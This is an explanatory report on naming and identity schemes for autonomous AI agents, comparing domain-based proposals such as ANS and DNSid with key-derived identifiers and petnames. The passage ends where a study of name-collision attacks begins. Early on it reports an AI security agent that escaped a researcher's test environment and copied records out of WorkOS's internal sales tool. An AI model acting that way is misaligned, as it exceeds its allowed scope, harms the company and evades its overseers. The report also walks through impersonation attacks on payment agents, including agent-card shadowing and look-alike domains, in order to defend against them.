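# Names and identity for autonomous AI agents: what domain name disputes, certificate failures and decentralized naming teach

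## What a name, a credential and an identity are

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that takes actions for a person or an organization, such as paying an invoice, booking a flight or publishing a page. Agents now deal with unfamiliar parties, including other agents. For example, one company's purchasing agent can request a price from another company's sales agent without an employee of either company reading the exchange. Each agent then has to establish who the other is before it sends money or data.

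Websites faced a similar problem in the 1990s. It was addressed with the domain name system and certificates, which bind a domain name to a cryptographic key. Several groups now propose ways to name agents. Some would build on domain names, some would use keys and public blockchains in place of the companies that sell domain names, and others would have platforms and payment networks keep lists of agents they have vetted.

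CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes a break-in at WorkOS, a maker of login software. On October 30, 2026, an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment copied a large batch of records out of a sales tool the company uses internally. The agent carried nothing that pointed to a responsible person, and WorkOS did not trace its owner. Investigators could not match the evidence with the logs until the researcher came forward after reading the company's first notice.

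### Four words

Norfield, an invented paper wholesaler, runs an invoicing agent. "Norfield" is a name, a label that other people use. A plumbing firm two towns away could use it too.

An identifier is a label that belongs to only one holder. NIST, the US standards institute, specifies in its *Glossary* that the label must be unique within a given context. For example, the handle "norfield" identifies one account on one platform but may identify a stranger's account on another. A model's hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the model's files can compute. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) do not count it as an identifier in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* because every copy of the model has the same hash. The hash identifies the model but cannot distinguish one running agent from another.

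A credential is signed evidence about its holder. For example, an auditor might issue a digitally signed statement that Norfield's invoicing agent passed a security review in March. The agent can then show it to anyone. The World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) common format for such statements became a web standard in May 2025, as Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reported. Under W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a successful check establishes that the credential is authentic and current, but the claims inside it may still be false. The relying party, the person or program deciding whether to trust the credential, has to judge the auditor for itself.

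An agent's identity is essentially who answers for what it does. In the usual sense, which NIST's guidelines follow, a digital identity is a set of attributes that uniquely describes a subject, and the subject is a human being. An agent has no legal standing, so Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that its identity has to be delegated by a person or organization. They also distinguish four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority delegated to it. Norfield might run a thousand copies of its invoicing agent on a model that ten thousand other firms also use. All those firms share the model and each copy is a separate process, but Norfield is the accountable entity because it answers for all thousand copies.

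*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends combining a unique identifier for each agent with credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent cannot pass on. A counterparty could then check whom it is dealing with, an investigator could attribute an act afterwards, and somebody could step in when an agent malfunctions. At WorkOS, attribution failed until the owner came forward.

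### How a domain name works

A domain name is an identifier that a chain of organizations keeps unique. Suppose Norfield wants norfield.example. The ending .example is reserved for illustrations and stands in here for one like .com. Norfield, the registrant, applies to a registrar, a company that sells names, and pays a fee. It must supply a name, postal address, email address and phone number, according to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). The registrar passes the request to the registry, the organization that maintains the database of every name under one ending. If nobody holds the name, the registry records it. Verisign is the registry for .com and GoDaddy is a registrar, according to GoDaddy's *What is the difference between a registry, registrar and registrant?* ICANN, a non-profit corporation formed in 1998, accredits more than two thousand registrars and contracts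 with the registries of generic endings such as .com.

For .com and most endings like it, nobody in this chain asks whether Norfield has a right to the word, and the first applicant gets it. A trademark owner who objects has to complain afterwards, often under an arbitration procedure called the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). Strangers cannot always see who holds a name, because privacy and proxy services let registrants keep their contact details out of the public directory. ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* describes these services. It also calls ICANN's own role very limited and says that role excludes financial transactions, website content and spam.

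Once Norfield holds the name, other people's software can turn it into a network address, a step called resolution. A customer's program sends norfield.example to a resolver, a lookup server that an internet provider typically runs. The resolver asks a root server, which directs it to the registry's servers for the .example ending. Those direct it to the name servers that Norfield chose, which return the address. *How Domain Name Registrations Work Behind the Scenes* describes the same sequence. Whoever controls the records on Norfield's name servers therefore controls where every visitor is sent. The system's size is part of its appeal to people who want to name agents quickly. CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026* reports an increase of 33 million names in a year.

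### Keys, signatures and certificates

Name resolution leads a program to a machine, but showing that it is the right machine takes cryptography. Norfield generates two mathematically linked numbers, called a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. A customer's program can then send Norfield's server a random challenge, and only the holder of the private key can return an answer that the program can verify with the public key.

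A digital signature applies the same idea to a document. Norfield's agent signs an invoice with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the invoice and that it has not changed since. If a thief alters the bank account number, the check fails. NIST notes that signatures do not protect against replay, so a thief who captures the genuine invoice can send it again and it will still verify.

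The customer still has to learn which public key is Norfield's. A certificate authority (CA) provides this information by signing a certificate that binds a name to a public key. In the most common procedure, domain validation, the CA asks the applicant to place a random value in the domain's records or on its web server, and issues the certificate when the value appears. A customer's program that connects to norfield.example and receives this certificate can confirm only that it has reached whoever controls norfield.example. CAs also sell certificates for which they check the organization itself, but few operators use them for agents, according to *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that would tie agent names to domain names.

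### How agents get their names today

An agent may run at a domain name, such as invoices.norfield.example. It may have an account handle on a platform, which the platform can withdraw. It may appear in a directory of tools, where other agents choose by reading names and descriptions. Or it may have a display name in an agent card.

The agent card belongs to Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing work between agents that Google published in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June. A card is a small file that the agent's operator puts at a fixed path on a domain. It lists the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts work and how to log in (Ghumare 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The name is compulsory, but the provider (the organization behind the agent) and a signature are optional (specification.website, *A2A agent cards*). Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a trimmed version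 of the format, has no provider field. Another draft standard, also called *AgentCard* (2026), does not require display names to be unique and relies on a partly random code to tell agents apart. So the name, which a person reads first, is text that the publisher typed.

Adoption is still limited. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organizations with a published card in August, but only ten had a card that a client following the standard could read. A2A also has no standard registry, so a company that needs to find many agents has to build or buy an index. Inside companies, agents often have no name of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

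*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, proposes a project on agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Names matter most for external agents, because a company can list its own agents but not everyone else's.

### Five harms

Squatting is registering a name in order to profit from someone else's claim to it. A week after Norfield announces its agent, a speculator buys norfield-agent.example and offers it to the company for $20,000. The speculator does not need to deceive customers, because the only intended buyer is Norfield.

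Look-alike names are close enough to a known name for a person or a program to mistake them for it. Some swap characters, as in norfie1d.example, which has the digit 1 in place of the letter l. Software that has the true name for comparison does well with these, because the character codes differ. It does badly with norfield-payments.example, which has no altered spelling and is a plausible address for a wholesaler's invoicing agent.

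Impersonation is using a name or credential to pass as someone else. The impostor may not need to register a name that resembles the victim's. Ghumare describes an attack, which the security company Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing, where an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their work.

A name collision can happen without anyone doing wrong. For example, two software firms might each publish an agent with the display name "InvoiceBot", and a customer's program might pick the wrong one from a directory. The customer's data would then go to a firm that never asked for it.

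Hijacking takes a name away from the party that already holds it. A thief who steals the password to Norfield's registrar account can point norfield.example at another server and then obtain a valid certificate, because the thief now does control the domain. Customers who saved the correct address years ago go straight to the thief. Outsiders will find this harder to spot than a look-alike, since the name is the right one. (Reverse domain name hijacking, despite the term, involves no theft of passwords: a complainant uses the arbitration rules in bad faith to take a name from its rightful holder.)

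### The $50,000 invoice

Courtney and colleagues open their draft with a case that combines a look-alike name with impersonation, retold here with Norfield as the supplier. A customer's accounts department tells its payment agent to wire $50,000 to Norfield's invoicing agent. The payment agent searches a directory, or follows a link in an email, and arrives at norfield-payments.example, which an impostor registered the week before. The card there gives the display name "Norfield Invoicing" and the provider "Norfield". The certificate is valid, the connection is encrypted, and the payment agent receives an invoice for the right amount with a bank account number on it.

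| Check the payment agent can run | What a pass shows | Result with the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Is the certificate valid for this domain? | A CA confirmed that the applicant controlled the domain | Passes |
| Does the other side hold the matching private key? | The server is the one the certificate covers | Passes |
| Is the signature on the card good? | Nobody altered the card after signing | Passes, since the impostor signed it |
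| Is the signature on the invoice good? | Nobody altered the account number after signing | Passes, for the same reason |
| Do the public registration details name Norfield? | The registrant typed "Norfield" | Unclear: a proxy service may hide the details, or they may be false |
| Does the domain match the one on file for Norfield? | The customer has recorded this domain before | Fails, if there is one on file |
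| Does a third party vouch that Norfield runs this domain? | An outside issuer made that link | The impostor has no such credential, but most honest agents have none either |

The first four checks all provide evidence of the same fact, that somebody controls norfield-payments.example and its keys. The signature on the card is the easiest to overrate, because a verifier can fetch the signer's public key from an address that the signer wrote into the signature. The impostor's card therefore verifies against the impostor's own key. As Ghumare stresses, A2A leaves the client to decide separately whether the organization behind the key is one it deals with.

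If an employee recorded norfield.example when the two companies signed their contract, and the payment agent pays only the company at that domain, the impostor gets nothing. Keeping a domain on file takes almost no effort and works well for regular suppliers. It doesn't help with a supplier the customer has never dealt with, and it blocks payment to the real Norfield if the company has moved to a new domain.

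The payment agent also cannot determine from any check in the table whether Norfield still controls norfield.example, or whether the software at the other end is the software that an auditor once examined. In a second case from Courtney and colleagues, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model, while the certificate stays valid.

A clerk with the same invoice might have noticed the unfamiliar account number and called to check. CircleID's *From Human Trust to Machine Cryptography*, an opinion piece of July 2026, uses this kind of loss to argue that trust based on human intuition and legal contracts breaks down entirely between agents. That seems too strong about contracts, since the companies that run the agents can still sue each other. But they have to find each other first, and by then a bank may be unable to recall a wire transfer.

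### Where the designs part

Every scheme for naming agents has to link a label to an organization that is responsible for it. The payment agent had no such link. The rival designs differ in how they create it.

They differ on price. A high fee makes it expensive to register a thousand plausible variants of "Norfield", but also burdens a student who wants to publish one agent. They also differ on how much to check before issuing a name. Software can test control of a domain or a key in seconds, while verifying that a company legally exists takes documents and time.

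Whoever does the checking can make mistakes or be hacked, so someone has to monitor the checker. Some designs use a public log that outsiders can audit, some use competing checkers, and some try to do without a checker.

When Norfield complains about norfield-payments.example, someone with the power to take the name away has to decide the case, and quickly enough to matter to programs that pay in seconds. Courtney and colleagues specify the checking and logging in detail but leave name allocation, fees and dispute arbitration to a later paper.

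The last difference concerns transfer. If Norfield goes bankrupt and a stranger buys norfield.example, customers' files still list that domain as safe to pay. A naming scheme can erase the old holder's track record, pass it to the buyer, or tie it to the company instead of the name from the start.

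## The case for building agent names on domain names

The case for building agent names on domain names is essentially that Norfield should not need a second name from another organization before its agents can do business. It already holds norfield.example. Its customers have the name in their files, the registry will not give it to anyone else, and any connected computer can look it up.

Most of the people who make this case work for companies that sell or operate domain names. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (2026), Jared Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argues that the domain name system (DNS) gave companies names, such as Amazon.com, that they could keep and build brands on. Without a similar shared layer for agents, he expects them to end up in "private silos", where one company's agents work best with the merchants and payment providers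 it prefers.

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (2026), by Naveed Ihsanullah of Identity Digital, a large registry operator, makes this case in more detail. Virtually every connected system can already resolve a domain name. Registrants have signed agreements, and procedures exist for disputes over who should hold a name. Encrypted web connections and email already rely on DNS to tie a message to an organization. DNS has run for more than forty years, and nobody has to migrate to it. A new naming system would need its own root of trust, and somebody would still have to connect its names to companies' existing domains. That last point is hard to answer, because if Norfield's agent had a name in a new system, customers would still need to find out that the name belonged to the company at norfield.example.

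Email already uses domain names to authenticate senders. Under a standard called DKIM, a company publishes a public key in its domain's records, and its mail servers sign outgoing messages with the matching private key. The receiving server fetches the public key and checks the signature without a central registry. Ihsanullah applies this pattern to agents, as does *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026). DKIM made it harder to forge mail from someone else's domain, but it did little about spammers who sign mail from their own domains.

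Ram Mohan, also of Identity Digital, makes a related claim about human readers in *When AI Makes Everything Look Real, the Domain Still Tells the Truth* (2026). He argues that a fraudulent site can copy a company's logo, layout and most of its web address, but not its registered domain. This is true, and it helps anyone who knows the real domain.

The case is weaker on accountability. Noss and Jeftovic write that registrars verify registrants under established policy, but this overstates the checks, since registration details may be false or hidden. A domain gives an investigator somewhere to start, which WorkOS lacked, but the search may not lead to a real person.

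### ANS, step by step

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), by Narajala, Huang and two colleagues, proposed a universal directory whose names resembled domain names. Courtney and colleagues reworked ANS in their April 2026 draft, cutting each name from six parts to three and tying it to a real domain.

Suppose Norfield releases the first version of its invoicing agent at invoices.norfield.example. The agent's ANS name is ans://v1.0.0.invoices.norfield.example, which consists of a fixed prefix, a version number and a host, the full domain name where the agent runs. The display name, "Norfield Invoicing", is included in the registration but is not part of the identifier. If Norfield changes even one line of the agent's code, it has to register a new version, but the host stays the same.

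Norfield sends its request to a registration authority, an organization that checks applicants and records the result. The request includes the host, the version, the agent's public key and at least one address where the agent accepts work. The registration authority runs the same test a CA uses for domain validation, and repeats it at every renewal and new version. It does not have to check that Norfield is a company or that it sells paper wholesale. Norfield can choose to provide further identification, such as a certificate for which a CA has checked the organization, or a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that stays with a company whatever domains it uses.

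Norfield then receives two certificates. A public CA issues the ordinary one for invoices.norfield.example, which other companies' software can already check. The second is an identity certificate containing the full ANS name, including the version. A private CA has to issue it because industry rules prohibit that kind of name in publicly trusted certificates. To check the identity certificate, a customer has to install the private CA's root certificate and trust whoever runs that CA, possibly the operator of the registration authority. Norfield generates its own private keys and never hands them over.

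The registration authority next signs a record of the registration and submits it to a transparency log. After that, nobody can edit the registration, and any correction requires a new version and a new log entry. The log is a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The log's operator signs the root. To prove that Norfield's entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighboring hash at each level of the tree, and anyone can recompute the root from those hashes and the entry. The proof needs about log₂ n hashes for a log with n entries, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30, which is less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that the log has only gained entries since an earlier root. Courtney and colleagues would also publish the root on a separate public ledger, so that outsiders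 could detect a backdated entry.

Norfield finally adds a few records to its domain, including ones that point clients to the agent's card and the log entry. Monitoring services then compare the live records with the sealed ones and publish any mismatch. They cannot revoke a registration. The registration authority must wait for reports from more than one monitor and recheck the evidence before it acts.

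A customer's payment agent can verify the result at three levels:

| Level | What the customer's software checks | What the extra check adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server's certificate is valid for the host | The check that web software already makes |
| Silver | The certificate's fingerprint also matches one in the domain's records | Catches a certificate that a CA issued to the wrong party |
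| Gold | The log also contains the registration | Shows which version the operator registered, and when |

Silver works only if the domain uses DNSSEC, a system of signatures on domain records. Otherwise, the software falls back to Bronze. With Gold, if the client can't reach the log, it relies on the first two checks and records the downgrade, so an attacker who can block the log can weaken the check. An agent can prevent this by supplying its log receipt itself.

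A level describes what one client checked at one moment. Two customers can reach different levels with the same agent, so an agent cannot itself be Gold, although sellers will probably be tempted to advertise Gold agents.

### DNSid

DNSid, Identity Digital's proposal, is narrower and deals only with who is responsible for an agent, now and in the past. Identity Digital (2026) describes it as the record of an agent's ownership, transfer and revocation, and leaves authentication to other systems. It has no registration authority and no name format of its own. In Ihsanullah's example, an agent signs a financial report and then terminates. Months later an auditor needs to know which company was responsible, which key was active at the time, and whether the company had revoked the agent.

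Suppose Norfield hires a contractor to run its invoicing agent at norfield.contractor.example. The contractor publishes one text record at _dnsid.norfield.contractor.example, which identifies the accountable entity by its domain name, norfield.example. The record also links to Norfield's public key, the agent's public key and a page with the agent's current status, and it refers to an entry in a log. Norfield signs the whole record, and the key that verifies the signature has to be on Norfield's own domain, so the contractor cannot name Norfield as the accountable entity without Norfield's cooperation.

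Norfield cannot claim an agent on its own, either. The first log entry, called the issuance, needs Norfield's signature and a countersignature from the agent's key. The countersignature, which Ihsanullah calls the agent's consent, is in practice the consent of whoever holds that key, here probably the contractor. If the agent changes its key, the old key has to sign for the new one. Norfield can revoke the agent at any time, but it cannot sign as the agent because it does not hold the agent's key.

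DNS holds only current records. If Norfield sold its domain, the new owner would control the keys and status pages that the old records led to. The lifecycle log therefore keeps the history of each agent's issuance, key changes, revocation, retirement and any move to another log. Revocation and retirement are both permanent. Reports that a retired agent signed remain good, but if Norfield revokes an agent because someone stole its key, relying parties should treat work from the period when the key was compromised as suspect.

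For the full check, a relying party first verifies Norfield's signature on the record. It then connects to the agent, checks both signatures on the issuance, and follows any key changes from the original key to the current one. Finally, it confirms on the status page that the agent is active. If the page is unreachable, the result is indeterminate and does not count as a pass.

Ihsanullah lets the accountable entity choose the log, which could be a blockchain or a log like the ones that record web certificates. But the draft defines no entry format for any kind of log, so customers can check Norfield's history only if someone has specified a format for the kind it uses and their software supports that format. This is a large gap because history is the scheme's main attraction.

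Unlike ANS, DNSid offers "pseudonymity with pierceability". An operator can register an opaque name such as agent-7f3a9c2b.example and list that same domain as the accountable entity. Counterparties learn that some registrant answers for the agent, but not which one. An investigator can try to identify the registrant through the registrar or the registry, using legal process if necessary. This works like a car's license plate, except that a vehicle office usually checks who is registering the car. The pseudonymity works best when each agent has its own separately registered domain, because counterparties can see that agents sharing a domain belong together.

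DNSid is voluntary for both agent owners and the services their agents use. The agent that broke into WorkOS would have been traceable only if its owner had published a record for it, or if WorkOS's tool had rejected agents without one.

### The $50,000 invoice again

The payment agent has arrived at norfield-payments.example, a domain an impostor registered a week ago. Under ANS, the impostor can register an agent there as easily as Norfield can at its own address, because the impostor controls the domain. The impostor passes the domain check and receives both certificates, and the log seals the entry. If the payment agent runs the Gold check, every part passes, but this shows only that somebody controls the domain and registered version 1.0.0 of an agent there within the past week.

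The date is somewhat useful because the customer could refuse to pay any supplier whose first log entry is less than 90 days old. The customer could also require a Legal Entity Identifier that matches its purchase records. The log entry remains after the impostor deletes the site, so an investigator has a dated record of the host and its certificates. But comparing the domain with the one on file is still what stops the payment.

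ANS does only a little better with the supplier that passes an audit and then changes its model. If the supplier registers the new version, customers can see that it differs from the audited one, but a dishonest supplier can change the model without registering anything. Sine writes that ANS lets a business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Courtney and colleagues claim only that their mechanisms establish which version an operator declared, and when. The monitors compare only published records, and the draft lists checks on running software as future work.

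With DNSid, the impostor can pass verification by naming norfield-payments.example as its accountable entity. If it names norfield.example instead, verification fails because the impostor cannot sign with Norfield's key or publish a key on Norfield's domain. A payment agent that expects to deal with Norfield can therefore require the record to name norfield.example.

This improves on keeping a domain on file. As long as the real Norfield controls norfield.example, it can move its invoicing to a contractor's address without customers' software blocking payment, because the software can verify the new address through that domain. Neither scheme does much for a customer who has never dealt with Norfield and doesn't know which domain to expect.

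### DNS-AID, Groundmark and Verisign's draft

Other proposals use domain records more lightly. DNS-AID, for example, helps software find agents. A domain holder publishes records that lead clients to an agent and describe how to connect, and nobody has to join a central registry. DNS-AID began at Infoblox, which sells DNS products, and the Linux Foundation (2026) launched it as a project in May. According to Courtney and colleagues, a client can use DNS-AID to learn where to connect and ANS to decide whether to trust what it finds there. A domain can carry both sets of records without conflict.

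Groundmark comes from Elliot Noss, formerly head of the domain company Tucows, and Mark Jeftovic of the registrar easyDNS. Its design is the closest to DKIM. Norfield would publish its agent's public key in a text record protected by DNSSEC, which Groundmark requires, and the agent would sign every web request it sends. The signature covers the destination address and a fingerprint of the request's contents, so a thief cannot redirect the request or alter the bank account number in it. It also includes a time, and the recipient must reject the request if that time differs from its own clock by more than five minutes. For riskier transactions, the recipient should also require a one-time value and reject any repeat. This protects against replay, which an ordinary signed invoice does not.

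None of this identifies Norfield as a company, which is intentional, because Noss and Jeftovic want anonymous agents to be able to operate normally. A customer who needs more can look for a second record, which leads to a signed statement about the operator from an outside identity service. *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a survey of the field by the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, reports that such a service has to disclose how it checked, and that Noss sees this as the main difference from the rival proposals. The second record is what matters for the $50,000 invoice, because the impostor can publish a key on its own domain but would have to deceive an identity service to get a statement that it is Norfield.

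Verisign, the registry for .com, proposes two new types of domain record. AIDISCA connects an agent's name to its protocol, capabilities, address and cryptographic data, and AIINDEX lists the domain names where such records exist. Verisign's *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery*, published on CircleID, describes domain names as a "foundational identity layer" for internet applications. ANS and DNSid use existing record types, so a company can publish their records with the tools it has today. A dedicated type is tidier, but the companies that host domain records would first have to support it.

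| Proposal | What a successful check establishes | Who runs it | Registration authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Who controls the domain's keys, and which version they registered and when | A registration authority, a private CA and a log operator, possibly all one company | Yes |
| DNSid | Which domain's registrant answers for the agent | The accountable entity, with a log it chooses | No |
| Groundmark | The request came from whoever controls the domain | The domain holder, plus optional identity services | No |
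| DNS-AID | Where the agent is and how to connect | The domain holder | No |
| Verisign's draft | Where the agent is and what cryptographic data to expect | The domain holder | No |

Only ANS needs a new kind of organization to approve registrations, but that organization can also refuse or revoke them. Under the other four, Norfield's only recourse against norfield-payments.example is to challenge the domain itself.

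### Where the proposals stand

ANS has the broadest institutional support. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on June 23 that it intended to host the project, and made this formal on November 10 at KubeCon in Salt Lake City. The project has a technical steering committee and eleven supporting organizations. CircleID lists Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among them.

The foundation described the seven-document specification as "now formalized". On the project's own site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the same documents as drafts under active development. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026) reported on November 19 that they were still at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0, and that a GoDaddy employee's proposal to mark them "Active" was pending. Anyone building on ANS now should expect changes.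 The foundation cites two early uses. A directory project called AGNTCY can verify ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder passes the conformance tests of a separate standard for finding agents. These connections are useful, but they don't show that businesses rely on ANS for payments.

DNSid has moved quickly for a one-company proposal. Identity Digital announced it on April 27 and submitted a first draft three days later. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined its advisory board in July (Domain Name Wire, 2026). In September Identity Digital spun the work out as a company called Known. CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* has since reported that Known had appointed four advisors.

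The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has been slower. Anyone can submit a draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it. The April version of the ANS draft expired on October 15, and DNSid's current version expires on December 31. At its July meeting in Vienna, the IETF held a special session on agent discovery, called DAWN, to test whether enough people would do the work and could agree on a task. According to Domain Brief, the session had not led to a working group by September, and participants had been discussing a draft charter since August. The IETF met again in San Francisco from November 14 to 20, but it is unclear whether that meeting settled anything about DAWN.

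### Objections

The full title of CircleID's article about the WorkOS break-in ends "and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It". It is fair to suspect a commercial motive when the industry promotes domain names for agents. Bladel (2026), in *ANS*, a GoDaddy slide deck for the registries and registrars that hold contracts with ICANN, put an estimate of more than a billion agents by 2030 next to a figure of about 350 million registered domains. The comparison suggests a large new market for that audience.

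But agents don't each need a domain. Norfield can name a thousand agents under norfield.example without paying a registrar extra, and ANS, DNSid and Groundmark all allow this. The objection is stronger against DNSid, because Ihsanullah writes that its governance and privacy properties are strongest when each agent has its own domain. That would benefit Identity Digital, which by its own count operates more than 34 million domains. Companies may also make money from registering agents. Courtney and colleagues set a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for a registration authority. At that rate, one authority would need about 114 years to register a billion agents once, and each agent must be registered again whenever its code changes. If ANS spreads, many companies will be able to charge for this service, and domain registrars are well placed to offer it.

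A motive to sell something is a reason to look closely at which parts of each proposal cost money and whether the security depends on them. It doesn't make a design bad, and the alternatives also come from companies with their own interests.

The quality of the ANS code is a separate worry. CircleID reported that a June 2026 review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that the reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration. Such code can show how the steps fit together, but it provides no security. That criticism now looks out of date. A July copy of the project's README at Ecosyste.ms describes a registration authority that issues identity certificates, a Merkle-tree log that keeps its entries, and a program that verifies log receipts offline, and the project site now invites developers to run these themselves. But the README is the developers' own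 account, and a second outside review would be better evidence.

The most serious objection concerns who runs ANS. Sine points out that no single company controlled the shared infrastructure the internet grew on. That is a good argument for DNS, but ANS's registration authority, private CA and log are all new, and the forty years of experience that Ihsanullah cites does not cover them. Slides from a June workshop at the ITU (2026), the United Nations telecommunications agency, draw a similar distinction, listing ANS among the proposals that use DNS only to get a client to the host and keep identity and history elsewhere.

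Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one entity may run both the registration authority and the log, and that an attacker who compromised that entity could forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root on an outside ledger, which would expose an operator that rewrote or backdated old entries. An operator could still seal a new false registration with an accurate timestamp.

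Their other remedy is to have one company register an agent and another company's log seal the entry. The protocol allows any organization to take either role, but Courtney and colleagues list a working market of several registration authorities as future work. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* describes a single interface for the whole sequence. For domains held at GoDaddy, software completes the domain check and adds the records automatically. This is convenient for a small firm like Norfield, but a break-in at one company could then compromise Norfield's domain, its agent registration and the records that the Silver check depends on. To address part of this problem, Courtney and colleagues would bar a registration authority from writing the fingerprint that Silver compares.

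DNSid is less exposed to a dishonest log operator, because the accountable entity and the agent sign the log entries, so the operator cannot invent them. But the accountable entity also picks the log, and an impostor could pick one that a friend runs, so each relying party would have to decide which logs it accepts.

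## The case for keys and blockchains instead of registrars

ANS, DNSid and the other proposals built on domain names assume that Norfield will still hold norfield.example next year. People who prefer keys and blockchains don't want to rely on that, and the .name ending is a recent example of the risk. Verisign runs .name, which began by selling names in the form neil.fraser.name. In April 2026 it asked ICANN for permission to discontinue all names of this form, including about 22,000 that people already held, and ICANN agreed in July. Neil Fraser had used neil.fraser.name for a website and email for almost 25 years. In *.name Termination* (2026), Fraser writes that the registrar emailed the news a month later. Fraser had chosen .name partly because Verisign did not run it, but Verisign then bought the company that did.

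Verisign withdrew the plan on November 5, after registrants filed formal objections and, according to Fraser's *.name Grandfathered* (2026), hired lawyers. ICANN then voided its approval. Domain Brief's *Verisign will bestehende .name-Registrierungen auf der dritten Ebene doch weiter betreuen* reports that existing names will continue as long as at least one registrar offers them. Patrik Fältström, a former chair of ICANN's security committee, had warned that a new holder of a name like fraser.name could receive the previous user's email. If an agent took payments at such an address, the new holder could receive those too.

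The programmer Tony Finch (2012) counts it as an attack on the link between a name and its holder when a central authority withdraws the name or gives it to someone else, whatever the authority's reasons. A thief with Norfield's registrar password, a bribed employee and a judge with a court order all rely on the same power to reassign the name, so a system in which nobody has that power would stop all three from reassigning it.

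The other half of the case is that software can use keys and blockchains without a person's help. In regulated finance, before an agent can be a counterparty, someone has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that programs on public blockchains already hold money and transact without such an account, but adds that this does not make them safer. An agent can also get a name without applying to anyone, by generating a key pair in a fraction of a second.

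### Identifiers that nobody chooses

The simplest way to do without a registrar is to compute the identifier from a public key. Norfield's invoicing agent generates a key pair and uses a hash of the public key as its identifier. When a customer's payment agent connects, it asks for the public key, hashes it and compares the result with the identifier on file. It then sends a random challenge to confirm that Norfield's agent holds the matching private key. Both checks run on the customer's computer. The .onion addresses of Tor, a network that hides where servers are, also derive from public keys, and according to *Revisiting Zooko's triangle*, this means nobody can redirect one to the wrong server.

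A squatter cannot register Norfield's identifier early, because nobody chooses it and it does not exist until Norfield generates the key. An impersonator would need a different key with the same hash. For a 256-bit hash, finding one would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷, which is far beyond any computer.

An attacker can fool people with less computation than it takes to match the whole identifier. If the identifier is written in hexadecimal, the attacker can generate keys until the first eight characters match Norfield's. This takes about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. A clerk who glances at the start of the string may accept the fake, but software would reject it because it compares every character.

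However, the string doesn't show that it belongs to Norfield, the paper wholesaler, so a customer has to learn that from some reliable source. A purchasing manager also cannot remember the string or read it out over the phone.

### Zooko's triangle and petnames

The programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn described this trade-off in his essay *Names* (2001). People want names to be memorable, secure (an attacker cannot make a lookup return the wrong answer) and decentralized (no central authority controls the names). He doubted that any system could have all three properties, a claim now known as Zooko's triangle.

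| Kind of name | Memorable | Secure | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name on an agent card | Yes | No, anyone can type the same one | Yes |
| Domain name | Yes | Yes, if the registry and registrar do their jobs | No |
| Identifier computed from a key | No | Yes | Yes |

Not everyone accepts the entry for domain names. Finch's argument implies that a name under a central authority cannot be secure, and *Ethereum Name Service* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also classifies the domain name system as neither secure nor decentralized. The disagreement is over the definition of security. For Wilcox-O'Hearn, a wrong answer is one that breaks the agreed policy on who owns a name, so a registry that ends a name as the policy allows is not attacking it. Customers can still be harmed if their payments go to the name's next holder.

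The older way around the triangle is to do without a memorable name that everyone shares. Wilcox-O'Hearn suggested that each user's computer could translate key-based identifiers into words that suit that user. These private labels are called petnames, and they work much like the names in a phone's contact list. One customer might save Norfield's invoicing agent as "norfield" and another as "paper bills". The labels only have to be unique within each list, and a stranger cannot edit them.

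This would stop the $50,000 payment. The payment agent looks up "norfield" in its own list, finds the identifier, and pays only the holder of the matching key. The impostor can call itself "Norfield Invoicing" on its card, but that doesn't change the customer's list. Like a domain on file, this works only for suppliers the customer already knows, but it keeps working if the supplier loses its domain.

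Wilcox-O'Hearn accepted that people could not say key-based names to each other or print them on billboards. Agents lose less than people, since they can attach the full identifier to a message. But the people who instruct agents still use words, and so do the language models inside the agents.

### Two agents with one name

Many programs that connect agents already keep a list of contacts, but some let the contacts write their own labels. Kumar (2026), in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the consequences in seven open-source products from six organizations, including Google, UiPath and Mozilla. Each product can act as a host, a program that passes tasks to several outside agents.

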